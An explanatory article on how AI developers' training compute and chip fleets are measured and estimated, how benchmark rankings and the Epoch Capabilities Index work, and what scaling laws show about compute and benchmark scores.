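# Compute scale and leadership on frontier AI benchmarks

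## What do "compute" and "benchmark leadership" mean?

In AI, "compute" means computing power, either the chips a developer has or the calculations those chips carry out. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, spend billions of dollars a year on it. Outsiders rank these companies by how well their models do on standard tests, called benchmarks. Whether companies with more compute rank higher depends on which kind of compute and which ranking one means, and people use both terms loosely. Forecasters often assume that they do. Much of the public data on both compute and rankings comes from one research institute, Epoch AI, which estimates how much compute developers use and publishes a ranking of models.

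### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them in the form 1e25, which means 10 to the power of 25.

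For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of the institute's database of models, derives the six by counting operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model computes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six.

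Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test of the formula because Meta published all the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that pre-training, the long first stage of next-token prediction, used 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. That is almost fifty times the compute used for the largest Llama 2 model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, at 3.14e23 FLOP, so Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much.

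In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design, N should count only the active parameters, because each token passes through only some of the model's blocks of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, so all its parameters count. Trinity Large, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts its training compute at 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4e25 FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 405B took, but Trinity Large took only about a thirtieth as much compute as Llama.

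The count also covers only pre-training. Developers then tune the model with further training, and Epoch records the compute for this fine-tuning in a separate column of its database. If a developer uses a lot of compute at this stage, 6ND underestimates the total.

### One run, the research budget, the whole fleet

"OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic" could refer to three different quantities. The first is training compute, the amount used to train each company's best models. The second is R&D compute, the amount used for all experiments and training but not for serving users. The third is the compute fleet, all the chips a company uses for any purpose, whether it owns or rents them.

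The compute used for a final training run is a small part of a developer's total R&D compute. A final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases, and Epoch AI excludes the smaller "derisking" runs that prepare for it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of it, respectively. These percentages are shares of spending, and the final run's share of operations is probably somewhat higher because research jobs tend to keep chips less busy than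 a final run does.

The gap between two companies depends on which quantity is compared. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute ($5 billion against $141 million, for periods that do not quite match). Based on the share of that compute each company used for final training runs, the ratio for those runs is about 15 to 1. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because it drops to about 12% without its video models.

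The fleet is larger still, and it is measured in a different unit. Because chips vary in speed, Epoch AI converts every fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, 2026, notes to the data on chip users). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind the median is 1.58 million, with an interval from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

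A company's fleet can supply far more compute than a single training run uses. An H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of that peak. At those rates, OpenAI's entire fleet could perform the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 12 to 20 hours. No company uses its fleet this way. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving products. If final training runs took a tenth of the rest, as in 2024, they used about a twentieth of the total.

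Using compute is also different from owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google owns an enormous amount of hardware but rents much of it out or gives it to other parts of the business, so its total is a poor measure of what Google DeepMind can use.

### Benchmarks and why people combine them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Benchmarks make models comparable, but only within a certain range of ability. In Meta's paper on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 405B scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 96.7% and GPT-4 scored 96.4%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the same four models scored 51.1%, 53.6%, 59.4% and 41.4%.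 The gap between best and worst was half a point on ARC Challenge and eighteen points on GPQA, and Llama 3.1 405B ranked first on ARC Challenge but third on GPQA. ARC Challenge had saturated, meaning that every strong model scored close to the maximum, so their order meant very little.

A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between models. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME (competition math problems). Neither score would do much to separate GPT-4 from a somewhat better or worse model. Epoch finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test can rank the models of 2023 and 2026 on one scale.

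The usual remedy is a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses a statistical model from educational testing to jointly estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they were not run on the same benchmarks, as long as benchmark coverage overlaps enough across the whole collection. An early edition used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

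The numbers on the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150, and these two scores determine the scale for all other models. A score of 160 therefore means nothing alone, but a ten-point difference is supposed to mean the same anywhere on the scale. The same gain raises scores more on some tests than on others. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

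Scores also depend on run-time compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer questions. In Epoch's data, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29% on OTIS Mock AIME when it answered directly and 71% when it could reason at length first. Both scores came from the same training run, so anyone ranking the model has to choose which setting to use.

### Ranks, gaps and rank correlation

A model leads a ranking when it has the highest score among all models released so far, whether by two points or eight, so a list of leaders doesn't show the size of the lead. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI with 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164, and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, third with 162. On the software-engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 was ahead, 167 to 164. By late October, Astra shared the top spot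 with Claude Opus 5.5, while Fable 5.1 was tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, so an AI model's score can change even if the model has not. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

To ask whether developers with more compute rank higher, one needs a measure of how well two orderings agree. The usual one is the rank correlation coefficient that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. For each of n developers, take the difference d between its place by compute and its place by score, then square the differences and add them up:

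$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that knowing one order helps little in guessing the other. Here is an invented example with four developers.

| Developer | Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Place by fleet | Best score | Place by score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 million | 1 | 164 | 2 | 1 |
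| B | 1.5 million | 2 | 166 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.1 million | 3 | 160 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 million | 4 | 150 | 4 | 0 |

The squares add up to 2, so the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Four developers can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those give 0.8 or more, so a coefficient this high would occur by chance one time in six. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

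Like ranks, the coefficient does not reflect the size of gaps. If D's score rose from 150 to 159, it would stay at 0.8. If C and D, who are ten points apart, swapped places, it would fall by exactly as much as it did from the swap of A and B, who are two points apart. With so few developers, a single one can also dominate the result. If A's score fell from second place to last, C and D would each move up one place and the coefficient would drop to −0.2, although B, C and D would still be in the order of their fleets. The short formula is exact only when there are no ties. When two developers tie, the standard procedure is to give both the average of the places they occupy and compute an ordinary correlation on the resulting ranks.

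### Two inferences

People infer benchmark leadership from compute, and compute from benchmark leadership. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, comes close to arguing from compute to leadership. His forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and the scenario's training runs are based on it. He projects that the leading company's compute will grow about fortyfold by December 2027, because the world's stock of AI chips will grow roughly tenfold and the leader's share of it roughly fourfold. But Dean assumes, explicitly as an illustration, that OpenAI will be in front and then works out how much compute it would have, rather than inferring the leader from the chips. A full argument from compute to leadership needs one more premise, that rivals' algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from each unit of training compute, is not much higher than the leader's.

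Epoch AI reasons in the other direction, from scores to compute. Some developers publish no parameter counts, token counts, or information about their chips. To estimate the training compute of their models, Epoch can take other models whose training compute it knows, fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and read off how much compute would normally go with the scores in question. This method also depends on the premise about efficiency, which Epoch tries to address by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. The result is an estimate of one model's training compute, not of how many chips the developer has.

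Even if every developer with a giant fleet scored well, a small developer with better methods might score just as well, and then a high score would be weak evidence of a large fleet. Epoch inferred some of its compute figures from benchmark scores, so a chart of scores against compute that includes them will show a relationship created by the curve-fitting. Epoch warns against using them this way and marks the method behind each estimate so that researchers can filter those figures out.

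## How is a developer's compute estimated when it is not published?

The developers of leading closed models rarely publish how many operations a training run took. Outsiders estimate the number from other public information, such as a parameter count, a number of chip-hours, a sum of money or a leak. Some of these estimates are accurate to within a few percent, while others could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

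### From parameters and tokens

DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2024, is among the easiest models to estimate because DeepSeek published both inputs to the 6ND formula. The model has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 1.02e24 FLOP, and Epoch AI records 1.0e24.

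When the inputs are known, the remaining error comes from the formula. Epoch AI counted, layer by layer, 7.0e18 FLOP used to train the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. The 6ND shortcut would give about 9.5e18, over a third more, because almost 30% of that model's parameters are in word lookup tables, which involve no multiplication. These tables hold a tiny share of the parameters in a model with hundreds of billions, so the shortcut is more accurate for today's large models than for small ones.

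A guessed input causes much larger errors. The Chinese company Zhipu AI said it had trained GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens but did not give the model's size. Epoch used an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters that seemed plausible and estimated 1.2e25 FLOP. If GLM-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, that estimate could be several times too high.

### From chips and time

When chip-time is known, the formula is

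$$\text{training compute} \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization}$$

Chips reach only a fraction of their peak speed, called utilization, because they spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Developers often don't report utilization, and an analyst who picks a value from the usual range of 30 to 50% can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.7.

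For Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, the estimate from GPU time is about 56% higher than the estimate from counting operations. Meta disclosed that training took 6.4 million GPU-hours but not the utilization. Epoch assumed 43%, slightly above the 38 to 41% that Meta reported for its 405-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model does not have to be split across two servers. At a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, this gives 9.8e24 FLOP. Counting operations from the model's 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives 6.3e24. Epoch recorded the geometric mean, 7.9e24.

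The two figures would agree only if the chips had run at about 28% of peak. They may have, or the GPU-hours may include more than the one successful run. Epoch generally prefers the operation count when its inputs are known, so 6.3e24 looks like the better figure. Epoch's table also gives 6.3e24 for Hermes 2 Theta, Nous Research's fine-tuned version of the same model, so the fine-tuned version appears to have taken less compute than the original. The two methods agreed more closely for Llama 2 70B, giving 7.7e23 and 8.4e23.

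### From a reported cost

Mistral AI, a French company, published neither the size of its February 2024 model Mistral Large nor the chip-hours used to train it. Press reports put the training cost at under €20 million. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, suggested that Mistral had rented H100s from the cloud company Scaleway at about €1.90 an hour. At that price, €20 million buys 10.5 million chip-hours, or 1.1e25 FLOP at 30% utilization.

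The price and the utilization are both guesses, and Epoch treated €20 million, a ceiling on the cost, as the actual cost. At 50% utilization, the same money would buy 1.9e25 FLOP. At €3 per chip-hour and 30% utilization, it would buy about 7e24 FLOP. If Mistral had spent half of the €20 million, all these estimates would halve. Because the errors multiply, cost is the weakest of the three starting points unless the price per chip-hour is also known.

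### GPT-4 and the confidence labels

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or hardware. Epoch estimates that training it took 2.1e25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, based on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B probably took more compute, but this is uncertain because its 3.8e25 FLOP lies inside that interval.

Most models have no interval of their own, only one of three labels. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates their present definition, in terms of 90% confidence intervals, to June 2024:

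- **Confident** means within a factor of 3 in either direction. It applies when a developer reports the compute, or when the analyst has to guess little more than the utilization.
- **Likely** means within a factor of 10. Epoch's example is MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the number format, which could change the answer fourfold. GLM-4 has this label too.
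- **Speculative** means within a factor of 31. It applies when the estimate consists almost entirely of credible ranges for unreported quantities, and Epoch's example is GPT-4.

A "Speculative" estimate of 1e25 means the true figure could be anywhere from 3e23, the compute of GPT-3, to 3e26. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* marks such points with a small question mark in its charts and explains that some of them come from leaks or from the model's own benchmark scores.

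The labels are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in a compute estimate. GPT-4's interval extends a factor of 2.6 below its estimate and 2.1 above it, which would fit inside the "Confident" band. Each label also reflects the most uncertain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model with well-known compute can have a low-confidence label because its dataset size is unknown. A model-specific interval is a better guide where one exists.

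Comparing two models' compute combines the errors in both estimates. If the errors are independent, two "Confident" estimates must differ about fivefold before the 90% interval for their ratio excludes equal compute. Two "Likely" estimates must differ about 26-fold, which is more than the gap between most competing models.

### From gigawatts to chips

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so fleet estimates start from other evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the fleets of five American developers from electrical power, spending, and the chips that parent companies own. Because these inputs are uncertain, Epoch gives each one a probability distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the resulting fleet. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90%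 interval.

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because it is the only one of the five developers to have disclosed its total capacity over time, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's yearly additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation. The mix matters because newer chips provide more computing power per watt. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, a newer Nvidia chip worth 2.5 H100s, draws about 2,100, so a gigawatt of GB200s has about 1.75 times the computing power of a gigawatt of H100s. Epoch also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overhead, which would mean fewer chips.

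OpenAI's compute can also be estimated by dividing its reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, by rental prices. This method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from power. The fleet therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 based on cloud bills and 4.5-fold based on power, so OpenAI's growth rate is less certain than the size of its fleet at the end of 2025.

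Anthropic had disclosed nothing comparable, so Epoch relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in a low number because it was promoting its lead in compute, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so Epoch allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Spending data suggest an even smaller fleet than the memo does. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, and 42% of OpenAI's fleet would be about 730,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because two Amazon sites that Epoch links to Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 between them, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and Google TPUs. The spending comparison may understate its fleet because its spending rose late in the year or because its Amazon and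 Google chips were cheaper.

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI lab, the hard part is estimating the lab's share of its parent company's compute. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total, and says these shares involve "significant guesswork". It estimates that Meta's lab uses about half of Meta's running chips, with a range from a third to four-fifths, because Meta also needs chips to recommend posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's chip count is the best known after OpenAI's, since most of its chips are in two data centers near Memphis that SpaceX has described in company filings.

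The figures for both year-ends are in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets. The December 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's launch announcement.

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Google's chips, guessed share |
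| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | A rival's power estimate |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | Meta's chips, guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) | Known data centers |

Even the official figures aren't fixed. The documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

OpenAI and DeepMind had the two largest fleets, but their order is uncertain. If their estimates are treated as independent and roughly lognormal, the probability that OpenAI's fleet was larger is about 60%. Epoch is much more confident that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, although the intervals for the two companies overlap, because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025. SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

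Epoch also counts developers' compute inconsistently. It includes the chips on which cloud companies run Anthropic's models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them, but leaves out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for them. Epoch thinks such choices could change the two estimates by 10 to 25%, and Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), gives 50% as the upper bound for OpenAI.

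### Spending since December 2025

As of late November 2026, Epoch had not updated its fleet estimates since September, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so its latest year-end estimates were still for December 2025. Since that December, SpaceX had rented one of its Memphis data centers to Anthropic, and Epoch estimated that this left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about equal power capacity by the end of the year, at 5 to 6 gigawatts each.

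Spending data cover more recent periods. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at 4 times for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and, according to press reports, $2.5 billion in 2024. It spent $6.8 billion in 2025, the same amount OpenAI spent in 2024. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public provided company accounts in place of press reports. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) gives $10 billion for the third quarter. The nine-month total is nearly three times the reported total for 2025.

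OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was equivalent to $40 billion a year, but comparing the two figures overstates Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic's figure is a late-year rate and OpenAI's is a full-year total.

Converting $10 billion into a number of chips is also imprecise, because compute prices vary. When customer demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The SpaceX deal is one indication of the premium. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for a data center with about 280,000 H100-equivalents and part of another. Even if that part were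 as large as the whole first site, the price would be about $3 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with the $1.95 that Epoch assumes Anthropic paid in 2024. Using the 2024 price would therefore overestimate how much compute Anthropic got at the higher price. Over several years, using an old price would instead underestimate compute, because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar.

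### The models with no estimate

Many of the strongest models have no training-compute figure, not even a speculative one. Epoch's 2024 table of training compute and scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, leaves the compute column blank for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and every Claude model from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's note on GPT-4o reads "Not known. But it's more capable than GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra, etc". Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Flash's total ought to include Pro's compute, which is also unknown.

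Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it still had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. In its key findings, Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, which it estimates at about 5e26 FLOP. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown several times over since then, so there may well have been larger runs that outsiders cannot estimate.

Some weak models also lack published compute figures. Leaving out Mistral 7B, which scored 14% on GPQA Diamond, does little harm because plenty of small models have known compute. The strongest models are harder to replace because few comparable models have known compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both reached 58% in Epoch's tests, while Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison with a published compute figure, scored 51%.

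Missing compute figures distort a comparison in different ways, depending on why they are missing. If developers withhold figures for their largest runs, the remaining models cover a narrower range of compute. The slope of score against compute can still come out right, but the correlation will look weaker than it is, and any conclusion about larger runs is extrapolation. If the missing models score unusually well for their compute and are concentrated among the large runs, the fitted slope will be too flat. If closed developers have better methods than open ones, a curve fitted to the open models describes the less efficient developers.

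Claude 3.5 Sonnet's seven-point advantage over Llama 3.1 405B is evidence that compute matters if Anthropic used five times Llama's training compute, but evidence that methods matter if it used half of Llama's.

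## Does more training compute raise benchmark scores?

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which one team trains many models with the same recipe and changes only the compute. The team knows how much compute each model used, so it doesn't have to rely on outside estimates. In these experiments, more compute reliably makes models better at predicting text and usually, but less consistently, raises their test scores. Comparisons of published models from different developers are much noisier.

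### Scaling laws for prediction error

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error, or loss, on text from outside its training data. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the right tokens.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of transformer models falls as a power law in the number of parameters and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a similar law with different coefficients in 2022. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, give the later law as

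$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that no amount of training can remove, because even a perfect model can't know every next word. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β are roughly equal, which means that a developer with a growing budget should raise N and D in step. Since compute is about 6ND, ten times the compute then pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the law depends on compute C alone:

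$$L(C) = E + \lambda C^{-\varepsilon}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor. With an invented exponent of 0.15, that factor would be 0.71, so each tenfold increase would remove 29% of the remaining removable loss. The loss keeps falling, but each reduction is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute.

These laws extrapolate well. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used the small runs to predict the loss of runs that took 300 times as much compute.

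### From prediction error to test scores

Benchmark scores do not rise at a fixed rate as loss falls. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are irrelevant to a given test. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that this averaging hides the useful signal. A benchmark also counts only whether the answer is right. If a model raises its probability for the correct option from 10% to 30% but still gives a wrong option 40%, its loss on that question falls sharply but its score stays the same.

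Scores can jump on long problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

Scores don't always rise with scale. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 open models and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, seems to fall with scale before it rises. Training data can also limit scores. When an Apple-led team trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, general question-answering scores rose with compute, but code and math scores stayed at chance.

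The usual way to predict a score is to fit two curves, one from compute to loss and one from loss to score. David Owen did this for Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), with 11 architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He used a scaling law to calculate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. He then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best mix of parameters and tokens, so a model with an inefficient mix counts as having used less compute than it did. To test the method, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of all but the largest models and checked its predictions against the largest models' results.

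Predictions of overall scores on benchmarks such as BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) were off by 6 percentage points on average when made one order of magnitude ahead in compute, and the errors grew at greater distances. Owen could predict more than half of the individual BIG-Bench tasks with an error below 10%, but some errors were much larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks. An error of 6 points is small enough to forecast roughly how good the next generation of models will be, but too large to predict which of two close rivals will come first. For example, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond is also about 6 points.

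Gadre and colleagues made better predictions, but for smaller models. They predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks to within one point, using runs that took a twentieth of the compute. They found single tasks hard to predict, because irregularities in each task cancel out only in the average. The 17 tasks are a favorable sample, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a very small model already scored at least 10 points above chance. Their largest model took about 6e21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

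### Why the curve is S-shaped

The Apple-led study, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leaves out the loss and fits accuracy directly to compute. If Q is the share of questions a model gets right, the law is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

with a separate A and α for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first subtract what guessing would earn:

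$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 25% on a test with four options then counts as 0, and 100% still counts as 1.

The table shows what this law implies for an invented benchmark with four options per question and an α of 0.25. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q′ by 0.56.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Accuracy corrected for guessing | Score on the test | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
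|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 25.1% | |
| 10 | 2% | 26.5% | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 11% | 33.3% | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 29% | 46.8% | 13.5 points |
| 10,000 | 50% | 62.4% | 15.6 points |
| 100,000 | 68% | 75.7% | 13.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 85.2% | 9.5 points |
| 10,000,000 | 88% | 91.3% | 6.1 points |

The law is the same in every row, but ten times the compute raises the score by anywhere from about one point to about sixteen. The gain is largest where corrected accuracy is around 37%. Near chance, a model can improve a lot before it favors the right answer over the wrong ones on many questions. Near the top, the model has few questions left to get right, and some of them may have wrong answer keys. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain mislabeled or ambiguous questions, so the real ceiling is often below 100%.

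A gain of 1.4 points would be too small to detect in practice, because most models in Epoch's table of GPQA Diamond scores have a standard deviation of two to three points. Two developers whose training compute differs tenfold could therefore appear equal on a test that is too hard or too easy for both, but fifteen points apart on a test of intermediate difficulty.

The S-shape also explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) included many more models of intermediate size in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, and several of these jumps became smooth S-curves that they could predict from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. Such predictions work only after scores have started to rise. Owen found that results from weak models alone predicted later scores poorly when a steep rise followed,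 and Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

The direct fit is accurate within the range tested. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K math problems. In a separate comparison, the direct fit had an average error of 1.5 points, while fits that first predicted the loss and then the score from it had average errors of 4.4 to 4.7. The researchers attribute the larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted score.

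The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence that scores rise predictably. A more flexible curve with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points but beat the simple law on six of the twelve benchmarks. All the models were dense, shared one recipe and were not fine-tuned. The largest used about 4e22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Comparing published models

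Ruan and colleagues looked for the same relationship in 77 open base models (models before fine-tuning) that other people had trained. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that share a recipe, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. The researchers combined each model's results on standard benchmarks into a few summary scores, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family, this first score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the line accounted for over 90% of the variation in the score (R² > 0.9).

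That R² is weak evidence that the relationship is a straight line, because open families usually have only three to five sizes. With three evenly spaced sizes, R² exceeds 0.9 whenever the middle model's score is between about 21% and 79% of the way from the smallest model's score to the largest's. The result is still good evidence that bigger members of a family score higher. The lines for different families are also at different heights, so the same compute yields more capability in some families than in others.

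In Epoch AI's comparison of models across families on GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP did little better than chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a gain of about 17 points for the same increase on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, with much more scatter. GPQA Diamond scores are also scattered, as a few models from Epoch AI's table show.

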